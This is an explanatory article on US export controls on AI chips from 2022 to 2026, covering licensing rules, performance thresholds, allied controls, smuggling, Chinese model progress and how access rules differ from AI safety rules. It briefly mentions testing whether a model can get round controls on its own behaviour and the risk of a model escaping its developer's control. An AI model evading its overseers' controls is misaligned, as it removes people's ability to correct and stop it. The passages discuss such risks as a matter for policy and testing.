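# AI chip export controls, national security policy and common AI safety rules

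## Two kinds of rule: who may have AI, and how it must be made safe

Export controls are government restrictions on sending goods, software or knowledge to other countries. They have been the main way governments act on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2022, when the United States first restricted China's purchases of the most powerful AI chips. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Governments have been slower to pass laws on how developers must test their models, report failures and be able to shut a model down. These laws, which include the EU AI Act, differ from place to place.

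Access rules govern who may have chips, models or computing power, while safety rules govern what any developer must do. The US chip controls do not require an American company that buys 100,000 H100s to test the models it trains on them, and under the same controls a Chinese company gains no extra access to chips by testing its models more carefully than anyone else. The US Commerce Department's conditions for selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), cover military users, supplies for American customers, security at the buyer's premises and the customers who would rent the chips, but not how the buyer's models behave.

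Access rules can still matter for safety. With fewer chips in circulation, fewer developers can train a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time), so a government has fewer developers to monitor. But an access rule only restricts who can obtain a technology, so it doesn't constrain a company that already has it lawfully.

### Why chips became the point of control

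Most of what goes into an AI model, including code, data and trained parameters, is stored in files that can be copied across a border in minutes. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that are sold, shipped and declared at customs.

Very few companies can make the leading AI chips. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design them, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates most of them. The circuits are so fine that printing them on silicon takes extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the latest machines for this, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. The other large makers of chipmaking equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

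A narrow supply chain helps a government enforce export controls only if those controls reach every chokepoint, and CSIS argues that the United States cannot do this alone. It is strong in chip design, but the Netherlands, Japan and others hold much of the rest of the chain. Chinese firms can still buy equipment that the controls don't cover. According to the news report *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear*, they legally spent that sum with the five toolmakers in a single year, 66% more than in 2022 and nearly 39% of the five companies' total sales. The US government's main answer is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. CSIS reads the December 2024 version as making effectively every chip in the world a US-origin product, at least on paper.

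Because chips can be counted, regulators can set numerical limits on them, which they could not do for algorithms. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps the computing power an exporter may send to China in a given chip model at half of what it has shipped to American customers in that model. It also requires a laboratory to test samples from every shipment. A November 2026 rule requires certain exporters to file monthly reports on the name, quantity and performance of the chips they send to five countries, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). Counting the chips shipped to China misses remote access, in which a company in Shanghai, for example, can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over a network.

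### How an export control works

The United States controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act is meant to protect national security by restricting exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. It covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian uses and military or similar ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

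Whether an exporter needs a licence, meaning government permission, depends on the item, the destination country, the buyer and the intended use. The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology, and each entry indicates which countries the item needs a licence for. AI chips fall under entry 3A090. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence, including Huawei and many other Chinese chip and AI companies. Some uses require a licence even for goods that appear on no list. For decades these were uses connected with weapons of mass destruction, but in October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China.

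In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) restated that the licence requirement also applies to buyers outside China whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. For example, it covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

An export that requires a licence may still be allowed, and the outcome depends heavily on the review standard, which sets officials' starting position. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular item, buyer and use with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, they refuse only if they find a specific problem.

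Changing the standard for reviewing licence applications can matter as much as changing the list of controlled chips. In January 2026, BIS kept the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, on the list and still required a licence to export it to China. But it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters who met certain conditions. In the Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that this change alone would bring in about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

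That rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual procedure. Access rules have probably developed faster than safety rules partly because one agency can change them so quickly. Joint action is far slower, even in export control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which a group of states keeps a common list of sensitive dual-use goods, needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and adding an item can take up to three years, according to CSIS.

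"Export" also covers more than shipment. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". If an engineer from Shanghai on a work visa reads controlled design files in California, the law treats the files as exported to China. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or naturalised citizens, as BIS explains in *Deemed exports*.

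BIS can exempt particular technologies from this rule, and it has largely done so for chips. As of June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, which contains the main chip licence requirements, exempted deemed exports from them, so under those provisions an American chip designer could employ foreign engineers without a licence for each. The same section's exemption for the trained parameters of controlled AI models was much narrower, covering only permanent regular employees of companies from listed countries. BIS dropped its control on model parameters altogether in November 2026.

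### Measuring a chip, and measuring a training run

To say which chips fall under entry 3A090, BIS needs a number for a chip's power. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already count it that way, so in practice the score is the datasheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

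For the H100 in its SXM version, which goes into large servers, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only "dense" arithmetic, without the technique, and a footnote on the Nvidia datasheet puts the dense figures at half. The calculation is then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800

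At 16 bits the H100 does half as many operations as at 8 bits, but on numbers twice as long, so its score is the same. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a chip under the limit just by quoting its speed for a longer number format.

The 2023 threshold for the strictest category is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. Chips that score 1,600 or more also fall into that category if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The TPP of individual chips can be added together to measure a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its limit at 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

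One weakness of TPP is that it leaves out memory. A processor sits idle when data doesn't arrive from memory fast enough, which often happens when a large model is answering users. The January 2026 rule therefore sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000 and a separate ceiling on the speed of the chip's connection to its memory. The H100 is below both ceilings, so it can qualify for case-by-case review even though its TPP is far above the threshold for control.

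Safety laws often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. TPP, by contrast, measures the speed of the hardware. At its peak, an H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, which is plausible for a large training run, 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. Above that level, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

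Legislators like to base thresholds on training compute because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older model that was above it.

### What a safety rule asks for

The January 2026 chip rule already includes a kind of independent evaluation. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no stake in the sale beyond its testing fee, must certify that the exporter's description of the chip is accurate. The laboratory checks whether the chip is too powerful to sell, while a safety rule uses similar scrutiny to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release as it stands.

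The usual starting point is pre-deployment testing, in which the developer tries to find out whether the model can, for example, help an untrained person make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or get round the controls on its own behaviour. A good result is less informative than a bad one, because testers may have failed to draw out an ability that users will later find.

The developer also has a financial stake in the result. Many proposals therefore call for independent evaluation by a private auditor or a national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models. How much this adds depends on the evaluator's access. An evaluator will learn more from a month with a version of the model stripped of its safeguards than from three days with the public version.

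Incident reporting catches problems that testing missed. The developer must tell an authority, usually within a fixed time, when a model has caused serious harm. What developers report depends on how the rules define an incident. Participants in a discussion that Brookings describes in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* wanted a shared vocabulary that separates near misses from actual failures. Without one, a country may have many reports because its models are dangerous or only because its definition is broad.

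The remaining element is the ability to stop a model, either by halting it in the middle of a task or by withdrawing it from use. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, this mostly requires engineering and someone with the authority to act. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters. Nobody can recall those copies, so safety depends entirely on testing before release.

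### Three degrees of harmonisation

Each state can impose these duties only within its own jurisdiction. Harmonisation means aligning different states' rules, and states can do this more or less ambitiously.

Mutual recognition requires the least change from states, because each keeps its own rules and accepts the other's tests as good enough. The United States and the European Union do this in aviation, where an agreement in force since 2011 lets each side's regulator rely on much of the other's work in certifying aircraft. The arrangement depends on trust, and after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the European regulator made its own assessment of the aircraft before letting it fly again. For AI, participants in the Brookings discussion thought that mutual recognition would need common terms, benchmarks and assessment procedures. They also thought that countries' rules differ mostly in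 language and infrastructure and much less in their goals. That may be true of governments on good terms, but it is harder to believe of governments that regard each other's AI as a military threat.

With common standards, states agree on one measure or method and each writes it into its own law. In export control, for example, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2005 on a new formula for the performance of computers, which BIS then adopted in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. Each government continued to make its own licensing decisions. A standard also gives influence to whoever writes it. Some participants at Brookings complained that small organisations and civil society can hardly get into the process at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and that European standards for the EU AI Act may become the world's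 default with little say for anyone outside Europe.

A binding treaty creates obligations for states under international law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires its parties to keep the regulator of nuclear plants separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to submit regular safety reports for the other parties to review. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, so a government that doubts another's report can do little under the convention except ask questions at the review meeting.

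## The US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2024

Before October 2022 the United States mostly restricted chip sales to China one buyer at a time. In 2015, for example, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because US officials believed that two supercomputers it had built with American processors were being used for nuclear weapons work. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring exporters to get a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, military or commercial.

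Part of BIS's reasoning, published in the Federal Register, was that controls aimed at particular uses only work if the exporter knows what the buyer will do. BIS thought China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and the armed forces share technology, made military uses harder to spot.

### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later renamed TPP, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip reaches a score of 4,800 at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Link speed matters because developers train frontier models on thousands of chips, which each do part of the work and keep exchanging results. With slow links, the chips spend much of their time idle.

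Nvidia's A100 was then the standard chip for training. It performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had set both thresholds to cover the A100 and anything better.

BIS reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial, and it expected about 1,600 additional applications a year for chips. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover them. It also widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

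The rest of the rule was meant to stop China from making such chips itself. Exporters needed a licence to send almost anything under US jurisdiction to a Chinese factory that made logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above certain densities. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory, even with goods that contained nothing American. BIS was more lenient with factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, and considered their applications case by case.

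### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

In November 2022, about a month after the new limits, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, an H100 modified in the same way. Neither chip crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. According to its technical report, its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication, so that data could move while the rest of the chip kept computing. BIS had already recognized the problem in October 2023, writing in the Federal Register that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

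The 2023 rule therefore dropped the condition on link speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. To stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones, BIS added the limit on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre. If a manufacturer cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 on about 275 square millimetres, a density of 6.0. The rule covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would still need a licence. Four equal chips would have a TPP of 1,248 each and would not need one, but the buyer would have more chips to connect.

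BIS also created a middle category for weaker data-centre chips and the strongest gaming cards. Companies could send these to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
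| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls just short of the middle category. That category begins at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, but it also includes chips with lower scores if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes of data a second, against the H100's 3.35. The 2023 rule had no limit on memory, so Nvidia could legally sell China a chip that was poor for training but, because of its memory, quite good for running finished models.

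The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some forty other countries, in most cases with a presumption of approval, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS only asked cloud companies for comments on remote access to chips.

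On the same day, BIS published a companion rule on chipmaking machines, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS also added two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List, according to its *Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Controls to PRC*.

### December 2024: memory and more machines

By late 2024 Huawei was selling its own AI chips, and BIS targeted what Huawei and its suppliers still had to buy abroad. The main rule of December 2024 was *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), counts new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and 140 additions to the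 Entity List. Many of those additions were Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, which earlier rules had largely not targeted.

The rule also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Leading AI chips depend on it, and nearly all of it came from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. A Chinese factory that managed to make a good processor would still need HBM to turn it into a competitive AI chip.

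This rule also had gaps. It didn't apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so the H20 remained on sale until the US government required a licence for it in April 2025. BIS also left CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, off the Entity List, although CXMT was trying to develop HBM. Chinese buyers had also anticipated the rule, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. BIS had recognised this risk in 2023, when it told companies asking for more notice that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

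### What the controls were for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the aim most clearly in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In April 2023 he described the method as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies.

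Seeking the largest possible lead conflicts with keeping a small yard, because there is always another chip, tool or country worth adding to the controls. BIS still said in 2023 that it wanted its controls to be "as focused as possible". But they expanded with every rule, and in January 2025 the Diffusion Rule extended chip licensing to most of the world. Much of the expansion was meant to fix gaps in earlier rules. Once Nvidia had designed the A800, for example, BIS could either widen the rule or accept that it had little effect.

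In the rules, BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls, but also cited human rights. The 2022 text mentions nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, the law firm Kelley Drye says the 2024 package was meant to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons, AI and advanced computing.

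Of the three rules, the 2023 rule overlapped most with AI safety concerns. BIS called large "dual-use" AI models particularly problematic because they could help someone design and use weapons of mass destruction, and it listed cyber attacks among the military uses of frontier models. Developers test for the same two dangers before they release a model. But BIS treated these dangers only as reasons to keep chips from China, and none of the three rules sets safety duties for developers. The rules also don't address the risk that a model could escape its developer's control, which would be as much of a problem in the United States as in China.

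The Biden administration addressed safety testing separately from the chip controls. Five days after the 2023 rule appeared in the Federal Register, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the chip controls stayed in force.

### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

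In October 2022, the equipment controls had an obvious weakness because they stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying China's advanced factories but did not stop ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American companies complained that they would lose business while China still got the machines.

Under American pressure, the Dutch government had withheld an export licence for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019, and none of them has gone to China. The new dispute was about older deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. After talks in Washington in January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with the United States to restrict exports of some of their chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments published the agreement.

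Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act made it easy to restrict chipmaking equipment, because the economy ministry can add goods to the control list by ordinance. It added 23 types of equipment, effective July 2023. The Dutch government had to use an exception to the EU's common list of dual-use goods. Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation lets a member state control other items for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used it to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines from September 2023. Neither government named China. Both listed the machines and decided each licence application separately, so they could say they were applying the same law to every country.

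Washington could also press its allies to adopt their own controls. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over exports of certain ASML machines to advanced Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two such models. BIS used the same incentive in December 2024, when it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan, from the new foreign direct product rule for equipment.

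European coordination went little further. Member states make their own licensing decisions, and the EU's common list has mostly followed international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block additions. Article 10 of the regulation lets one member state require a licence for items on another's national list, but no state has to. European law also has no close equivalent of the American control on almost anything that goes to an advanced chip factory. Its catch-all clause for unlisted goods mainly covers weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Politics probably mattered as much as law. Most of the trade at stake was ASML's, so the other governments had little reason to quarrel with Beijing. China accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in each of the first two quarters of 2024.

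### Smuggled chips, scarce chips and Chinese chips

If the controls work, Chinese developers should have fewer good chips than they want. Smuggling reduces this effect by a very uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

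If all 140,000 chips in the median estimate were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in China that year, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. By this rough comparison, smugglers supplied about as much computing power at the median as legal sales of Nvidia's best permitted chip, and about 7% as much at the low end. Court cases do little to narrow this range, since they cover only the smuggling that investigators found. In one of the largest cases, US prosecutors announced in December 2025 that a single network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

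Chinese developers have mostly said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far more to research. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, however, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough chips to train several more generations of models.

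All of them had an audience in mind. A founder who is behind has reason to blame the chips, and an executive on an earnings call has reason to sound well supplied. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model is more convincing because it contains a specific and unflattering admission. The company wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, which is what the controls are supposed to limit.

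Chinese factories had not made up the difference by the end of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip then had about four-fifths of an H100's TPP, so that output would equal at most about 160,000 H100s. The American company xAI had more Nvidia chips than that at one site in Memphis. In December 2025, Chris McGuire, a former US official who had worked on China technology policy, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips provided about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's output, and predicted that the share would fall.

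Both men had reason to think the controls were working. Huawei announced much larger production plans for 2026. Even the low figures overstate what Chinese factories produced. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei's stock included more than two million processor dies made by TSMC, which Huawei had obtained despite the controls. Dies are the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, and Huawei's best chip used two.

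### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports similar gaps on the group's own index, with an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The four-month gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the difference Epoch AI found between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

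The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, so the private figure may be closer to what users experience. The gap is also wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

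US and British government testers broadly agree that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced models, judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI, its British counterpart, measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder reports in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months by July 2026. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it was about seven months behind, though AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it rests on few scenarios.

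These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models but sometimes keep their newest ones closed temporarily, so China may be slightly closer than the figures suggest. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the gap wider. The Hindustan Times, in *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, mentions complaints that Chinese developers train on the output of American models. If they do, some of their progress depends on having stronger models to copy, and it would slow down if they took the lead.

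A chip shortage may also limit how many people a company can serve more than it limits the quality of the company's best model. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and its recommended set-up has 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A Chinese company with few chips can train such a model but struggle to serve it to millions of customers. This hardly matters abroad, because any cloud provider can download the weights and run them on legally bought Nvidia chips. In August 2026 Chinese companies had built seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and the controls do nothing to limit that use.

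### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics see the narrow gap as a sign that the controls have backfired. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had given Chinese competitors the motivation and state support to move faster. A member of Congress had passed on a similar warning in the comments on BIS's 2022 rule, from a constituent who feared that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more inventive. According to the Hindustan Times, they design many of their models to run efficiently partly because American restrictions make computing power hard to get.

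Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. On this view, Beijing would have spent the money anyway, and without the controls Chinese developers would have had the same engineers and efficient designs, and several times as many chips. The three-month gap would then be smaller or gone.

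Neither side can prove its case from the size of the gap, because nobody can observe a China without controls. The timing makes this even harder, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and DeepSeek's parent company already owned about 10,000 A100s when the controls began. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had trained on H800s, so R1's success mostly shows how weak the 2022 thresholds were. If the later rules had a strong effect, the gap should have widened since. The figures from Epoch AI and Raschka have stayed at three to four months, which is some evidence against a strong effect so far, although American sales of better chips to China since January 2026 could have hidden such an effect.

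Chips are not the only thing that matters. Amazon has far more of them than Moonshot, but Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American companies with the best models keep them closed.

The two claims are also partly about different industries, and both could be true. The controls may have slowed the development of Chinese AI models for a few years while speeding up Chinese chipmaking. If so, the US gained an earlier advantage in exchange for a later disadvantage. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how soon AI reaches the capabilities that the US government worries about.

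In chipmaking, comparing types of equipment could separate the effects of the controls from those of China's older industrial policy. If Chinese toolmakers have gained market share much faster in the types that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict than in the types they don't, the controls probably caused the difference. If their share has risen at similar rates in both, the industrial policy explains more. Chinese firms spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in a single year, which suggests that they still prefer foreign machines where they can get them. This favours Huang's side of the argument, because without the controls they would probably have bought even more abroad.

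For models, the most useful figure would be how much computing power Chinese developers use for training and the preceding experiments. Suppose a developer gets within three months of the frontier on a tenth of its rivals' computing power. If extra chips then bring it no closer, the controls were never holding it back. If it catches up soon after a large delivery of H200s, while similar Chinese companies without them stay where they were, the controls' defenders are right. Few developers publish such figures. DeepSeek gave the number of chips and hours for V3's final training run, but left out the cost of its earlier research and experiments.

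## Country tiers, chip sales and limits on rented computing, 2025 to 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, including allies. BIS feared theft and smuggling even from vetted companies in friendly countries. But it also expected foreign companies to find good uses for AI that American ones would miss, and thought American developers might need large data centres abroad to stay ahead. It therefore tried to steer the biggest clusters of chips towards countries where it considered diversion unlikely.

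### The three country groups

| Group | Members | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the UK | No limit on quantity |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A limit for each country of 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

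The limit for the middle group had several exceptions. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, but the exporter had to notify BIS before any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to JD Supra. An American cloud company could get general approval to build abroad if it kept at least half its computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could roughly double its country's limit.

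The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. It covered only closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and BIS exempted any that were weaker than the best open-weight model. The control would therefore have protected only the lead that closed models hold over open ones, which was about three months in December 2026 by Raschka's measure.

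The rule would have required companies that held controlled weights abroad to guard them against theft. BIS quoted a warning from President Biden that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked protections, but the rule addressed who could hold the models and how securely, and did not require developers to test them.

### Why BIS never enforced it

Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft objected, mainly to the limits on the middle group. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in that group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't count on American ones. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission complained that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule and wanted it to allow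 fewer chip purchases without a licence.

Smith's warning was more convincing as a forecast than as a description of 2025, when Huawei could make few AI chips and had plenty of customers at home. A government that felt insulted by its place in the middle group could still have waited for Huawei or invested in alternatives.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that the Trump administration would drop it. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day and went on to the UAE. Both countries were in the rule's middle group and wanted far more chips than its basic limit allowed.

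BIS had no replacement ready. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. The text of the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure what still applied. For example, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule had moved an older requirement on sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to a different section of the regulations. BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force.

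### The H20, for 15% of the revenue

The administration was at first stricter than its predecessor on direct sales to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%.

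The 2018 export control act bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that August that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect. The payment was also hard to reconcile with the stated reason for the control, because it would not make the H20 any less useful to China's armed forces. If the chip could not help them, Nvidia should not have needed a licence. Lutnick's argument about dependence avoids this problem, but it supports selling the chips whether or not the government takes a share.

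There was little revenue to share because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Even if all of those sales were to China, a 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

### The H200, for 25%

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

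The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) formalized the policy and introduced case-by-case review. Its ceiling of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) is just above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200 as an example of what it covers. The bureau set this ceiling to let particular chips through, whereas it had set its 2022 threshold to catch the best chip on sale.

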